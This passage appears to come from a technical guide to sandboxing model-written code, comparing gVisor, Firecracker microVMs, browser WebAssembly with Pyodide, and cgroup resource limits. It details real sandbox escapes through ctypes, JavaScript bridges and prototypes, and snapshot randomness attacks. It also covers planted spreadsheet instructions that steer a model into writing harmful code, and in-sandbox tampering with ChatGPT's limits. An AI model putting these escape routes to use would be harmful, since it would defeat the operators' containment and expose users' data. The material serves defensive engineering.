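The best evidence comes from the Chinese technology company Tencent, which runs millions of gVisor sandboxes a day to train coding agents. The agents try to repair real software and succeed if it passes its own tests, so a sandbox that breaks correct programs would corrupt the training. Tan, Liu and Chen (2026), in *Scaling Agentic-RL Sandboxes to the Millions with gVisor at Tencent*, compared the results of 74,379 test cases in gVisor and runc. At first, 85.18% passed in gVisor and 86.78% in runc. After Tencent's engineers fixed the problems they found, 86.91% passed in gVisor.

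The engineers conclude that gVisor now causes almost no loss of correctness. The overall figures support this, but the results vary between collections of tests. In one collection of 7,046 cases, gVisor still passed about 65 fewer than runc. It did better than runc in several others, probably because some tests pass or fail at random.

One of the worst bugs produced no error message. Programs use a system call named "poll" to wait for activity on several files or connections. gVisor's version changed a field that Linux leaves unchanged, which made tmux, a program that manages terminal windows, check a closed connection over and over. This used 96.6% of a processor core in every sandbox. Tencent noticed only because its machines were unusually busy, and a provider that checked only failed sessions would have missed it.

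Other failures came from missing features. gVisor lacked a system call that copies part of one file into another, which made 16 tests of the file-sharing program Syncthing fail. It also lacked several virtual files in /proc and /sys. Interactive terminals sometimes handled signals differently from Linux.

Many apparent gVisor failures had other causes. An Android project often failed in gVisor because one part of the build deleted a folder while another was still writing to it. The same build failed in five of seven runs with runc. gVisor's slower system calls had only made an existing bug more likely to break the build. Another test failed about a third of the time on any system, depending on the order of the tests.

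Tencent's engineers have contributed more than ten fixes to gVisor, so other users benefit too. In September 2026 the project also announced support for systemd, the program that starts and supervises services on most Linux systems, which required adding several major kernel features to the Sentry. Tan and colleagues advise anyone whose command fails in gVisor to try it with runc before blaming the sandbox. A provider can do this safely with its own test programs, but shouldn't rerun a customer's untrusted code in the weaker container.

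## Firecracker and a virtual machine for each session

A microVM is a small virtual machine with its own kernel and very few virtual devices. Because the code inside it runs on a real Linux kernel, a microVM avoids most of the compatibility problems that Tencent had with gVisor. The best-known program for running microVMs is Firecracker, which Amazon Web Services (AWS) built for Lambda, a service that runs short programs for its customers. AWS released Firecracker as open source in 2018.

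AWS Lambda originally gave each customer separate virtual machines and used containers to isolate that customer's programs from one another inside them. *Firecracker* (Agache, Brooker and colleagues, 2020) describes two drawbacks. Blocking a system call made the containers safer but could break a customer's program, and programs were hard to pack efficiently into fixed-size virtual machines. The engineers wanted to run thousands of different customers' programs on one server, and a company with a popular hosted interpreter has the same problem.

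### How a processor runs two kernels

A kernel controls the computer with privileged instructions that the processor does not let ordinary programs run. Hardware virtualization, a feature of modern processors, adds a guest mode in which a second kernel can use such instructions but affects only its own virtual machine. The host keeps a table that translates every memory address the guest uses into an address in that guest's share of physical memory, so the guest cannot access memory outside its share.

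Some guest actions need the host, such as sending data through a network card that doesn't physically exist. The processor then leaves guest mode and returns control to the host. On Linux, KVM handles some of these exits inside the host's kernel and passes the rest to a monitor such as Firecracker, an ordinary program that imitates the missing hardware.

When the model's script opens sales.csv, the guest's kernel answers the call without involving the host. If the file isn't in the guest's memory yet, the guest's kernel requests numbered blocks from its virtual disk, and Firecracker reads them from a disk image. The host doesn't handle the guest's file names. Agache and colleagues chose this design for security, because file systems are large and complex, and a guest that can request only blocks has much less of the host's kernel to attack.

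A microVM also slows different jobs than gVisor does. gVisor adds time to every system call, whereas a microVM runs most system calls about as fast as plain Linux and adds overhead to disk and network access instead.

### A small monitor in a jail

Before Firecracker, most Linux hosts paired KVM with QEMU, a general-purpose monitor with more than 1.4 million lines of code and over 40 virtual devices, including sound and video. A flaw in any device that a guest can reach may let the guest take over the monitor. Firecracker has about 50,000 lines, written in Rust, which prevents most memory errors. It provides a network card, a disk, a serial port and a partial keyboard controller. The disk code is around 1,400 lines, and the keyboard controller code is fewer than 50. AWS left out graphics processors, USB and the start-up firmware that Windows needs.

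Each microVM has its own Firecracker process, which a second program, the jailer, confines before the guest starts. The jailer gives Firecracker a nearly empty file tree and separate process and network namespaces, removes its privileges and applies a seccomp filter. The filter permits 24 system calls and checks their arguments. It also permits 30 device commands, most of which KVM requires. gVisor's Sentry needs more host system calls. Farrow (2020) put the number it is allowed at 68 in *Musings*, an editorial in a magazine for system administrators.

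An attacker who starts with a Python script has to break these barriers in turn:

1. The guest's kernel. A flaw like Copy Fail would make the script root inside its microVM. The design assumes that this will happen and treats the whole guest as hostile.
2. The virtual machine. The attacker needs a flaw in Firecracker's few devices, which a hostile guest kernel can feed with malformed requests, or a flaw in KVM.
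3. The jail. An attacker who controls Firecracker has an unprivileged process that can see almost no files. Getting further requires a flaw in the host's kernel that one of the permitted calls can trigger.

A flaw in KVM can let an attacker skip the third step, because KVM is part of the host's kernel and the jailer confines only Firecracker. KVM adds about 120,000 lines to the code that a provider has to trust. AWS's *Run isolated sandboxes with full lifecycle control*, which announced Lambda MicroVMs in June 2026, therefore overstates the separation when it promises "no shared kernel and no shared resources between users". Each guest has its own kernel, but guests on the same server share the host's kernel and processors.

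Firecracker, like gVisor, is open to side-channel attacks when sessions share a processor. Agache and colleagues recommend turning off Hyper-Threading, keeping the host's own defences on, and preventing guests from sharing memory or files. AWS does all this for Lambda, but anyone who installs Firecracker on their own servers has to set it up themselves.

### Start-up time, memory and creation rate

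According to the introduction to *Firecracker*, a microVM boots in less than 125 milliseconds and needs less than 5 MB of memory beyond what the guest gets, and one host can create up to 150 microVMs per second. The measurements later in the paper support these figures to different degrees.

The memory figure holds up best. Firecracker used about 3 MB per virtual machine, whatever the size of the guest. Cloud Hypervisor, a similar monitor from Intel, used 13 MB, and QEMU used 131 MB.

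The start-up time is closer to a best case. When the engineers started 50 microVMs at once, 99% of them booted within 146 milliseconds, and with 100 at once, within 153. They timed each boot from after the machine was configured until the guest's first program began. The guests had no network connection, which would have added about 20 milliseconds, and they used a kernel stripped of almost every driver. Ubuntu's standard kernel added another 900 milliseconds. In their summary of the results, Agache and colleagues describe boot times of "as little as 150ms".

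Firecracker's specification keeps the limits of 125 milliseconds for startup and 5 MiB for memory overhead, for a machine with two processors and 256 MiB of memory. Starting the Firecracker process usually takes about 12 milliseconds more. With another 20 milliseconds for the network connection, a new session would take up to about 157 milliseconds before Python starts.

The engineers did not test the creation rate directly. Their test with 50 machines at once suggests that the rate is realistic, since 50 starts every 146 milliseconds is more than 300 per second. But this calculation leaves out configuration time, and the server had 48 processor cores and no other work to do.

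### The memory for 1,000 sessions

Suppose a provider keeps 1,000 sessions open and gives each one 256 MB. The monitors and the guests use memory separately:

| Monitor | Per machine | 1,000 monitors | 1,000 guests | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firecracker, as measured | 3 MB | 3 GB | 256 GB | 259 GB |
| Firecracker, at its limit | 5 MB | 5 GB | 256 GB | 261 GB |
| Cloud Hypervisor | 13 MB | 13 GB | 256 GB | 269 GB |
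| QEMU | 131 MB | 131 GB | 256 GB | 387 GB |

The server in the paper had 384 GB of memory, so these sessions would fit with Firecracker but not with QEMU. Firecracker itself uses only about 1% of the total, so the provider can save far more by choosing the guests' size well. Each guest's 256 MB also has to hold its kernel. A session that loads a large table may need 1 GB, and 1,000 such sessions would need about 1,003 GB.

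The guests' column is a maximum, because the host supplies memory only when a guest first uses it. Providers can therefore promise more memory than they have. AWS has tested promising 20 times the real memory and processor capacity, and runs Lambda at up to ten times. This works for Lambda because its customers' programs are unrelated and rarely all busy at once. If a code interpreter's users all upload spreadsheets at the same time, its provider can't safely promise as much.

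Lambda also keeps a few booted machines in reserve, so that customers don't wait even 125 milliseconds. The average number it needs is the rate of new sessions multiplied by the start-up time. At 40 new sessions per second, that is 40 × 0.125 = 5 machines. But if loading Python and its data libraries brings the start-up time to 3 seconds, the same service needs 120 machines, each using memory while idle.

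### Starting from a snapshot

A snapshot removes most of this wait. The provider boots one microVM, starts Python, loads the usual libraries and pauses the machine. Firecracker then saves the guest's memory, device state and processor registers. Every new session starts from a copy of this saved state, with Python already running, so the kernel and libraries don't have to load again.

The host can resume a machine before reading all its saved memory, and fetch the rest when the guest needs it. For a machine with two processors and 512 MB of memory, Firecracker's documentation gives a target resume time of less than 8 milliseconds on Intel and less than 3 on ARM. These targets don't include finding a server, fetching the snapshot or connecting the network, which take longer. In *Using Lambda MicroVMs as a sandbox for Claude Managed Agents*, AWS promises that the complete service will start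 in less than a second.

Snapshots can also save money during a session. When a user is inactive, the provider can store the whole machine and stop paying for its memory, then restore it when the next request arrives. Lambda MicroVMs can do this automatically and allows each session up to eight hours of running time. The saved file contains everything the user had in memory, so it needs the same protection as the user's upload.

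### Clones that share their secrets

Machines started from one snapshot are identical, even in the parts that should differ. Brooker (2022), an AWS engineer and one of Firecracker's designers, calls this perhaps the biggest challenge of cloning. Programs use random numbers to make encryption keys, access tokens and identifiers. A random number generator computes each number from its internal state, so two machines that start with the same state can produce the same numbers.

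An attacker can exploit this without escaping their virtual machine. They open an ordinary session, read the generator's state from memory, and calculate the values that other sessions will produce. A secret that existed when the provider took the snapshot is even easier to steal, because every customer receives a copy.

*Restoring Uniqueness in MicroVM Snapshots* (2021), which Brooker co-wrote, proposes two remedies. One lets a program mark memory for the kernel to erase when the machine is suspended. The other, VMGenID, gives every restored machine a new random identifier. Firecracker writes this identifier into the guest's memory and notifies the guest's kernel, which uses it to reseed its random number generator. Linux has supported this since version 5.18, or since 6.10 on machines that use DeviceTree to describe their hardware, as many ARM machines do.

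Linux Plumbers Conference's *#snapsafe* (2022) points out that even with VMGenID, random number generators inside programs stay identical, as do identifiers that already exist. Python's ordinary random module is an example, since it chooses its starting state when it loads. A user who draws a random sample in two sessions might get the same sample twice, and a program that makes passwords this way would make predictable ones. AWS's *#SNAPSAFETY* (2024) describes the kernel's renewal as "slightly racy", meaning a program may get a number from the old state just after the restart. Since version 6.8, Linux can notify programs that they have been cloned, but the notice may also arrive late.

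AWS's *Working with snapshots* therefore advises developers to create identifiers and secrets only after a machine starts. AWS also provides a hook, a piece of code that runs at that moment, to replace any created earlier. Code that takes its random numbers from the kernel, including Python's secrets module, is safe. Programs that rely on OpenSSL, a common encryption library, need AWS's modified version.

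The provider of a hosted interpreter should take the snapshot before any user's data or credentials enter the machine. After each restart, it should reseed the kernel's random number generator, then reseed Python's generators and replace the session's access token, and only then accept the upload. The provider can test the reseeding by starting two sessions from the same snapshot and checking that their first random numbers differ.

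### Firecracker, gVisor and containers compared

In *Blending Containers and Virtual Machines*, Anjali, Caraza-Harter and Swift (2020) compared how much of the host's kernel ordinary Linux, gVisor and Firecracker expose by recording which kernel code ran under each. They also benchmarked speed. They found that gVisor and Firecracker both made the host execute substantially more kernel code than ordinary Linux did, although both are designed to keep programs away from that kernel.

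The finding is less damaging than it sounds, because a guest's program can influence the host only through the monitor or KVM, while a container's program chooses its own system calls and arguments. Agache and colleagues also cite earlier research that found only 3% of kernel bugs in frequently used code, which in their experience is mostly what a monitor uses. They are engineers judging their own product, but their point explains why the amount of code is a poor measure of the danger.

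The speeds measured in 2020 are out of date because gVisor's developers have since rebuilt its slowest parts. Firecracker was also slow in some respects at the time. It handled disk requests one at a time and managed about 13,000 small reads per second on hardware capable of 340,000, and its network connection reached roughly a third of the host's speed. Either limit would hardly affect an interpreter that opens a few spreadsheets.

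Google's more recent start-up figures favour gVisor, but they describe Google's own service, and a snapshot can remove much of the difference.

A microVM is a better choice than gVisor for strangers' code that needs unusual Linux features, makes very many system calls or installs large packages. It gives users a full kernel, and the interface to the host stays narrow whichever features they use. But the provider must maintain a guest kernel as well as the host's, reserve memory for every guest and handle snapshots correctly. gVisor suits a provider that already manages containers and runs mostly short calculations. It needs no virtualization hardware, but some programs will fail in it. An ordinary container is enough for one person's own code on a machine without secrets.

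### Virtual machines inside rented machines

Firecracker needs hardware virtualization, which often determines whether it can be used. A rented server is usually a virtual machine itself, and Firecracker works on one only if the cloud provider allows nested virtualization, which lets a virtual machine use the processor's virtualization features to run its own virtual machines.

Running Firecracker on EC2, AWS's general rental service, long required renting a whole physical machine. *I tried nested virtualization* (Akaike, 2026) reports that AWS added nested virtualization to ordinary rented machines on 12 February 2026, and that even the smallest physical machines had been quite expensive by comparison. The feature works on recent Intel-based machine types. In that month's Hacker News discussion, *AWS Adds support for nested virtualization*, an engineer at the sandbox company E2B called it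 "really big news" for services like theirs. Other commenters noted that competing clouds had offered it for years.

Nesting adds a third layer. AWS describes its own hypervisor (the software that runs virtual machines) as the bottom layer, with the customer's rented machine running on it and the microVMs running inside that machine. AWS guarantees the separation between rented machines, but the separation between microVMs inside one of them depends on how well the customer maintains KVM and Firecracker. An attacker who escapes from a microVM reaches the rented machine and every other session on it, but would also need to escape from the rented machine to reach AWS's other customers.

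The extra layer also makes exits from the guest slower, because they have to go through the bottom hypervisor too. Agache and colleagues measured Firecracker on a physical machine, so a provider that uses nested virtualization can't assume the same start-up times and should measure its own.

### Services that use microVMs

Many providers avoid this work by buying the sandbox as a service. AWS's Bedrock AgentCore uses Firecracker, though its network restrictions let data out through DNS lookups. E2B also runs its customers' code in microVMs, and Vercel, a web hosting company, offers Firecracker sandboxes for code written by agents. InfoQ (2026) reports that Microsoft's Azure uses microVMs based on its own Hyper-V, while Google's sandbox for agents uses gVisor and Cloudflare's uses containers. With Lambda MicroVMs, a company can also keep control of Claude's code execution by running the code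 in its own AWS account, while Anthropic runs the model.

A service that uses Firecracker may still run several sessions in the same virtual machine. An ordinary Lambda function keeps its microVM and its running process between calls, for up to 12 hours in the 2020 design. AWS never puts two different functions in one microVM, but all users of an application may call the same function. If a developer builds an interpreter this way, one user's spreadsheet may still be on the disk when the next user's code runs. Lambda MicroVMs lets the developer avoid this by starting a new machine for every user or session.

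### Folders shared into the machine

A virtual machine protects only what stays outside it. If a provider or desktop program shares a host folder with the guest, the code inside can use that folder as it could in a container, without attacking the virtual machine. A July 2026 report on the local mode of Claude Cowork, which runs code in a virtual machine on the user's computer, drew attention to this risk.

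Firecracker's original design has no folder sharing, so a hosted interpreter usually copies uploaded files into the guest and copies the results out. This is harder for desktop assistants, because people want them to work on files in place. They can reduce the risk of sharing files with the guest by sharing one project folder instead of the home directory, and by making that folder read-only when the task requires no changes.

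The same limit applies to tools and network access. Help Net Security's *Strands Box* (2026) notes that isolation doesn't control how an agent uses a tool once the tool is inside the sandbox. Strands Box, an AWS sandbox still in preview, therefore checks each action against written rules and a record of earlier actions. For instance, a rule can block web requests after the agent has read a file from a folder of customer data. Brooker, who also wrote about this design, concedes that such checks require more trusted code, and a bug in that code could let an agent bypass the rules. The checks don't cover files that the user has given the agent direct access to, so a rule can't protect them.

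## Running the code in the user's browser with WebAssembly

A provider can run the model's code in the user's browser instead of on its own machines. The assistant's web page receives the Python that the model has written, runs it and sends the output back to the model. Browsers can do this because of WebAssembly, a portable instruction format whose programs can access only their own memory and call only the functions that a host program gives them. In a browser, the host program is the page's script, written in JavaScript.

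### How WebAssembly confines a program

A WebAssembly program, called a module, keeps its data in linear memory, a single row of bytes that grows in steps of 65,536. If a module with only 65,536 bytes tries to read byte 70,000, the browser stops it with an error called a trap. *Bringing the Web Up to Speed with WebAssembly* (Rossberg, Titzer and colleagues, 2018), a revision of the 2017 paper that introduced the format, explains that the module's instructions, its record of function calls and the browser's own data all lie outside linear memory. A malicious module can therefore corrupt its own data, but it can't rewrite its code or jump into the browser's code.

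Browsers can enforce this limit without checking every access in software. Each access adds a fixed offset to an address that the program computes. Both are 32-bit numbers, so each is less than 2³² and their sum is less than 2³³ bytes, or 8 GiB. On a 64-bit computer, the browser reserves 8 GiB of addresses for the module and marks those beyond the module's actual memory as inaccessible, so the processor catches any access to them. The reservation adds little overhead because only the part in use needs physical memory (*Exploring the Use of WebAssembly in HPC*, 2023).

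A module also has no built-in way to open a file or contact a server. The official standard, W3C's *WebAssembly Core Specification* (2024), states that WebAssembly provides "no ambient access to the computing environment". The host program must supply a function for any such action when it loads the module. A module that receives only a function for printing text can only calculate and print. But the format doesn't limit what the supplied functions do, so a carelessly written host program can give the module all of its own access.

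The browser checks a module's instructions before running them. Every instruction has a type. For example, the instruction for adding 32-bit integers takes two as input and leaves one as output. The checker goes through the code once, tracking which values would be available at each point. It rejects the module if an addition would have only one integer available or if a jump would leave its enclosing block irregularly. The target of some calls is determined only while the program runs, so the browser checks the target's type then and traps if it is wrong.

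Rossberg and colleagues proved that a module passing the check can only finish with values of the expected types, trap, or run forever. Other researchers then verified the proof by computer and found a few minor errors in the draft, which the designers corrected. The proof covers the format's design, so a browser that implements the format incorrectly may still be vulnerable.

The design also leaves data inside the module poorly protected. *WADE* (2026), a paper on detecting attacks against WebAssembly programs, points out that all of linear memory stays writable and that compilers omit a common defence against overwriting the stack. If a crafted spreadsheet exploits a bug in a Python library written in C, it can corrupt the interpreter's data and falsify the results. It can also put harmful content into the page if the page displays the module's output without checking it.

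The browser adds its own barrier around WebAssembly. Chrome runs a page in a separate process with few rights on the computer, much as the jailer confines Firecracker. Slides from a 2024 talk at Black Hat, a security conference, describe the steps of an attack. The attacker first exploits a bug in V8, Chrome's engine for JavaScript and WebAssembly, and then escapes a second sandbox that limits the damage such bugs can do. This gives the attacker control of the page's process, but reaching the rest of the computer still requires a flaw in Chrome's process sandbox or in the kernel.

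### Python in a browser tab

Pyodide is the standard Python interpreter compiled to WebAssembly. The compiler, Emscripten, also generates JavaScript that imitates the parts of an operating system that Python expects. According to *Sandcastles, Not Sandboxes* (Tokarev and Pearl, 2026), the folders that Python sees under Pyodide are ordinary JavaScript data structures. To analyze a file such as sales.csv, the page copies it into one of these folders, and Python opens it there without access to the user's real disk. The file never has to leave the computer, but anything the code prints from it still goes to the model.

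Ordinary calculations and many data libraries, including NumPy and pandas, work in the browser, but programs that depend on the operating system usually don't. panel-live is an open tool that, as of April 2026, ran Python entirely in the browser. Its documentation, *Known Limitations*, warns that code can't start threads or other programs. Pyodide's documentation adds that Python's modules for sockets, threading and multiprocessing can be imported but don't work. Because the import succeeds, a model may make several failed attempts before it changes its approach, so the provider should list these limits in the model's instructions.

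Python can still make web requests without sockets. Since version 2.2.0, the Python library urllib3 has passed them to the browser's own request functions, as urllib3's *Pyodide, Emscripten, and PyScript* explains. The lack of sockets therefore doesn't guarantee that Python is offline.

Packages written purely in Python usually install without changes. Those with parts in C or another compiled language need a build made for Pyodide, and users can't freely choose the version of such packages, according to xlwings, which makes Python tools for Excel. A script written for a particular version of pandas may therefore fail even though pandas is available.

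The memory limit matters most for large files. The panel-live documentation describes 2 GB as a hard limit of WebAssembly. But 32-bit addresses allow 4 GiB, so the lower figure probably comes from how the software is built. A script that loads a 700 MB table and makes two copies of it needs 2.1 GB, which exceeds the lower limit.

Start-up time depends heavily on the download. If the interpreter and its libraries come to 30 MB, downloading them at 20 megabits per second takes 12 seconds. Rossberg and colleagues found that the instructions can be checked at 75 to 150 MB per second, so this step would take at most 0.4 seconds. Compiling the code adds more time, but the browser can keep the compiled code for the next visit, which they found could make a later start about ten times faster.

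In a test on small numerical programs, WebAssembly ran seven within 10% of the speed of ordinary compiled code, and nearly all in less than twice the time. These results are only a rough guide to Pyodide's speed, because they are several years old and come from C programs, whereas Pyodide runs a whole Python interpreter. Pyodide is at a further disadvantage when a library would normally use threads to spread a calculation over several processor cores.

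### Risks that move to the user

With this arrangement, the provider's servers no longer run untrusted code, and users don't share a kernel or a disk with one another. An endless loop freezes the user's tab but uses none of the provider's computing time. A user who deliberately breaks out of Pyodide reaches only their own browser, which they already control.

Planted instructions are more dangerous because if a stranger's spreadsheet causes the model to write harmful code, that code runs in the victim's browser, where the victim is logged in. Pyodide's "js" module lets Python code use the page's JavaScript. *SoK* (2024), a survey of research on WebAssembly security, notes that browsers also apply the same-origin policy to WebAssembly modules. The policy restricts the flow of information between pages from different origins (combinations of protocol, domain name and port), but it doesn't restrict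 what code does with data from its own origin.

Code running in the assistant's page could read the conversation on the screen and the data the page has stored in the browser. It could also request the user's older conversations from the assistant's server. The browser would attach the login cookie to this request, even if the provider had marked the cookie unreadable by scripts.

A safer arrangement runs the code in a web worker on a separate domain and restricts its network connections. A web worker is a background thread that can't directly access the page's contents. The table compares this arrangement with two simpler ones that don't restrict connections.

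| Model-written code can... | In the assistant's page | In a worker on the same origin | In a restricted worker on a separate domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read or change the conversation on screen | Yes | No | No |
| Read data that the assistant stored in the browser | Yes | Some of it | No |
| Send requests as the logged-in user | Yes | Yes | No |
| Send data to other websites | Yes | Yes | No |
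| Freeze the page | Yes | No | No |

The assistant's page opens an invisible frame, a page within the page, from a domain that has no accounts and sets no cookies. A subdomain of the assistant's own address would also be a different origin, but some of the assistant's cookies might be valid there. The frame starts a worker, which loads Pyodide. If the code runs too long, the frame can end the worker while the rest of the page keeps working.

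The provider then adds a content security policy, a set of rules that a server sends with a page to limit what the page may load or contact. The policy should permit Pyodide's files and the approved packages, all stored on the sandbox's own domain, and block every other connection. The browser enforces the policy, so it still applies if Python reaches JavaScript through the bridge. A worker loaded from a web address is subject to the policy sent with its own script, so the provider has to send the policy with that script as well as with the frame.

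A content security policy doesn't stop a page from navigating to another URL, and code could leak data by putting it in that URL. This is another reason to run the code in a worker, which can't navigate.

The assistant's page and the frame exchange messages. The page should send only the code and the file that the user chose, never an access token. It should check where each reply comes from and display it as plain text or an image, because rendering a reply as HTML could run a harmful script in the assistant's origin.

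### Pyodide on a server

Pyodide also runs on servers, in programs that execute JavaScript, such as Node.js and Deno. Scripts in Node.js, the best known of these, can normally read files and start other programs with all the rights of the service. Deno requires the operator to grant such permissions explicitly. Developers like Pyodide on a server because they can add it to an existing application with two lines of code and don't need to manage a separate container.

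WebAssembly's memory rules still apply, but code can leave the module through functions that the host program supplies. Tokarev and Pearl of the security company Cyera tested seven products that relied on restrictions inside Python. Several blocked the "js" bridge, but all of them left ctypes available, a standard Python module that calls functions written in C. Under Pyodide, code can use ctypes to find and call functions that Emscripten has left in the module, including some that run text as JavaScript in the host program. The attacker then has the page's rights in a browser, or the server's rights in Node.js.

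The effect of the escape depends on where Pyodide runs. One of the seven, stlite, packages Python dashboards as web pages or desktop applications. By default, its desktop applications run Pyodide in a process with a browser's restrictions. An optional setting runs Pyodide in Node.js instead so that the application can use folders on the computer, but this also lets the same escape reach the user's files. The developers made no change and consider isolation the responsibility of whoever distributes the application.

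n8n, a tool that connects a company's databases and online services into automated workflows, let users add Python steps. It ran them with Pyodide in Node.js and replaced the Python function for system commands with one that raised an error. Tokarev and Itach (2026), in *N8Scape (Pyodide sandbox escape)*, reached the same ability through ctypes, and also through an internal Pyodide function that ran code where the replacement had no effect. n8n's developers had assumed that blocking a function removes the ability behind it.

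An attacker needed an account that could create or edit workflows, which many employees may have. Even where n8n ran in a container, the attacker could reach its database from inside, make their own account an administrator, and gain access to all the company's stored credentials. Tokarev and Itach date the fix to 24 December 2025. n8n now runs ordinary Python in a separate process. Corgea's *n8n Vulnerable to Arbitrary Command Execution in Pyodide based Python Code Node* lists this method as optional from version 1.111.0 and the default from 2.0.0.

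Grist is an open-source spreadsheet program whose formulas are written in Python, and operators could choose Pyodide as the sandbox for them. *Cellbreak* (Tokarev, 2026) reports three ways a formula in a malicious document could run commands on the server. One used the links between Python's objects to recover functions that Grist had hidden. The developers had assumed that Pyodide was itself a barrier, but according to the official record, MITRE's *CVE-2026-24002* (2026), "pyodide on node does not have a useful sandbox barrier".

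Grist 1.7.9, released on 20 January 2026, runs Pyodide in Deno by default. Operators can skip Deno with a setting, but this makes the attack possible again. Even with Deno, Grist's configuration lets the code read environment variables, where operators often keep passwords. Tokarev warns about the danger to companies that use Grist as an online service, but he also reports that Grist's own online service uses gVisor, so this attack doesn't apply to it. Grist's developers had long recommended gVisor to others who run the software on a server.

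The language model company Cohere built Terrarium to run code written by users or models. It ran Pyodide in Node.js inside a container and gave Python a few JavaScript objects meant to be harmless, including an imitation of a web page's "document". CERT/CC's *Terrarium contains a vulnerability that allows arbitrary code execution* (2026) explains the flaw. An ordinary JavaScript object inherits properties from a common ancestor, the prototype, and Cohere had not accounted for them. Code in the sandbox could follow these properties from the imitation document to a function that creates new functions, and from there to all of Node.js.

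The same feature of JavaScript can let a WebAssembly module use functions that the host program never listed. The module requests them, and JavaScript looks them up in the prototype of the object that holds the list. In *Escaping a misleading "sandbox"*, an August 2025 talk at WHY2025, the security analyst Thomas Rinsma described how a malicious module could use this to run arbitrary JavaScript without any bug in the browser. A host program can prevent this by supplying its functions in an object that has no prototype. Pyodide's users supply Python rather than a WebAssembly module, so they can't use this trick directly, but a service that accepts WebAssembly modules has to guard against it.

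Cohere fixed the flaw in the inherited properties in version 1.0.1 and then ended the project in April 2026. The ctypes flaw, which Tokarev and Pearl had reported separately, still works in that final version. CERT/CC recommends upgrading to 1.0.1 and doesn't mention the ctypes flaw, so anyone who still uses Terrarium should move to another sandbox. Both flaws let an attacker run code inside Terrarium's container, which is then the only remaining barrier.

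Deno helps only if its permissions are narrow. Hugging Face's smolagents offered Pyodide in Deno as an option for running model-written code until Hugging Face removed it in May 2026. The option gave Deno permission to start other programs, so code that escaped from Pyodide could start them too. mcp-run-python, a tool that lets assistants run Python, left the "js" bridge open and gave Deno access to the machine's local network address. GitLab's *CVE-2026-25904* (2026) warns that Python code could use this access to send requests to internal services. The project has ended, and INCIBE's *CVE-2026-25905* (2026) says a fix for the open bridge is unlikely.

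In langchain-sandbox, another abandoned project, Tokarev and Pearl found a function for running system commands that worked through Emscripten's imitation of the operating system. They report that Deno's permission for starting programs didn't apply to it. An operator who relies on Deno alone therefore has to trust that its permissions cover everything Emscripten can do.

Tokarev and Pearl recommend removing ctypes where users don't need it, permitting only approved Python modules and deleting the dangerous Emscripten functions from the module. They recommend these measures in addition to a separate process or container with few rights, not as a replacement for it. For strangers' code on a shared server, that outer barrier should be gVisor or a microVM, for the same reasons as with any other program. Inside it, ordinary Python is usually a better choice than Pyodide, which lacks threads,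 subprocesses and many packages, and adds only a barrier that the provider can't rely on.

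## Limiting processor time, memory, disk and processes

A script that loops forever or fills the disk can disrupt every session on the host without escaping its sandbox. Providers therefore limit each resource separately, and on Linux they mostly use cgroups to do this.

The kernel presents a cgroup as a folder of text files. The provider's software assigns the sandbox's processes to the cgroup and writes a number into the file for each resource. *Control Group v2*, the Linux kernel's documentation for the current version, states that the main limits start at "max", meaning no limit. A provider that forgets to set one therefore has no protection for that resource. A process that can write to these files can raise its own limits, so the sandbox must not have write access to them. Cgroups also work with the stronger barriers, because gVisor's Sentry and a Firecracker microVM both run as ordinary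 processes on the host.

### Processor time

A program that exhausts a machine's resources is typically a loop that never ends, and a model can write one by accident. For example, a loop might add 0.1 to a total, starting from 0, until the total equals 0.3. Rounding makes the total 0.30000000000000004 after the third addition, so it never equals 0.3 and the loop keeps running.

The file cpu.max holds the processor time that the group may use, followed by the period in which it may use it, both in microseconds. A setting of "50000 100000" allows 50 milliseconds in every 100, or half of one processor core. When the group has used its share, the kernel makes it wait for the next period. The program runs more slowly, but the user gets no error message.

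A second file, cpu.weight, divides a busy processor between groups in proportion to their weights. Two sessions with the default weight of 100 get half each, but either can use the whole processor while the other is idle. Weights waste less capacity than fixed limits, but they don't stop a lone session from running at full speed indefinitely, so a provider needs cpu.max as well.

Neither setting replaces a time limit. cpu.max limits how fast a program uses processor time, so the endless loop above would run forever at half a core and use 12 hours of processor time a day. A program that only sleeps would use hardly any processor time, but it would keep its memory and its place on the host. A time limit can't replace cpu.max either, because a script with 32 threads on a large server can use 48 minutes of processor time in 90 seconds.

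cpu.max has one gap. The kernel can't yet limit real-time processes this way, and Linux runs those ahead of ordinary ones. A program needs special rights to become a real-time process, which is another reason to start sandboxes without capabilities.

### A timer outside the sandbox

A Python program can set an alarm that interrupts it after a given number of seconds. This works for well-behaved programs, but hostile code can cancel the alarm or start a second process that keeps running after the first one stops. Harmless code can also defeat the alarm, because models often write Python that catches every error and continues, and this may include the error that the alarm raises.

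*Secrets of the ChatGPT Linux system* (2024), a blog post, shows how easily code can reach controls inside the sandbox. The blogger found that the web application that received ChatGPT's code ran under the same user account as that code, which could edit the application's source files. Those files contained a 1 GB upload limit and a function that seemed to report how much time a Jupyter kernel had left. He never got an altered version to run, because the environment reset itself whenever he restarted the application. He added that removing the upload limit shouldn't gain anything, since OpenAI ought to enforce it elsewhere too. Time limits also need to be enforced outside the sandbox, because the provider has to assume that hostile code has changed everything inside it.

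The provider's server should therefore start the timer when it sends the code. If time runs out, the server writes "1" to the control group's cgroup.kill file, and the kernel kills every process in the group, including any that are just starting. Killing processes one by one is less reliable because a program may create new ones faster than the server can list them. With a microVM, the server can instead end the whole virtual machine.

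Killing the whole process group also destroys the tables the user had loaded. A gentler method is to interrupt the running code first, as Ctrl-C does, and kill the group only if the code is still running a few seconds later. A user who makes an honest mistake then loses one calculation instead of the whole session.

The model must also be told why its program stopped, or it will probably run the same program again. When code in Anthropic's sandbox calls the request's other tools, each piece of Python may run for up to 90 seconds. If it runs longer, the tool returns an ordinary result with a failure code and a timeout message. In the newest version of the tool, Claude is also told about the limit beforehand, so it can split up a long job. A separate, longer limit applies to the whole tool call, and exceeding it produces the error "execution_time_exceeded".

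Automatic retries weaken any limit that applies to one run. Twenty attempts of 90 seconds each take half an hour, so the provider should also limit the total time for a request.

### Memory

A common way to run out of memory is to merge two tables on a column with repeated values. If one customer number appears 20,000 times in each table, the merged table has 400 million rows for that customer. With five columns of 8-byte numbers, those rows take up 16 GB.

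The file memory.max sets a hard limit on a group's memory. When a group reaches it, the kernel tries to free memory, for instance by dropping cached files. If this isn't enough, the kernel kills a process in the group and leaves other groups alone. Python can't report an error when it is killed this way, so the user may see only that the session has restarted and the variables are gone, although files on the disk survive. The provider should pass this information to the model, which may otherwise write code that uses tables that are no longer loaded.

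When memory runs out, the Linux kernel may also kill the wrong process. In ChatGPT's design, the web application and the Jupyter kernel share a container, so a script that uses too much memory could cause the Linux kernel to kill the web application, which receives the next piece of code. The memory.oom.group setting makes the Linux kernel kill all the processes in the group together, and the provider can then start a clean sandbox.

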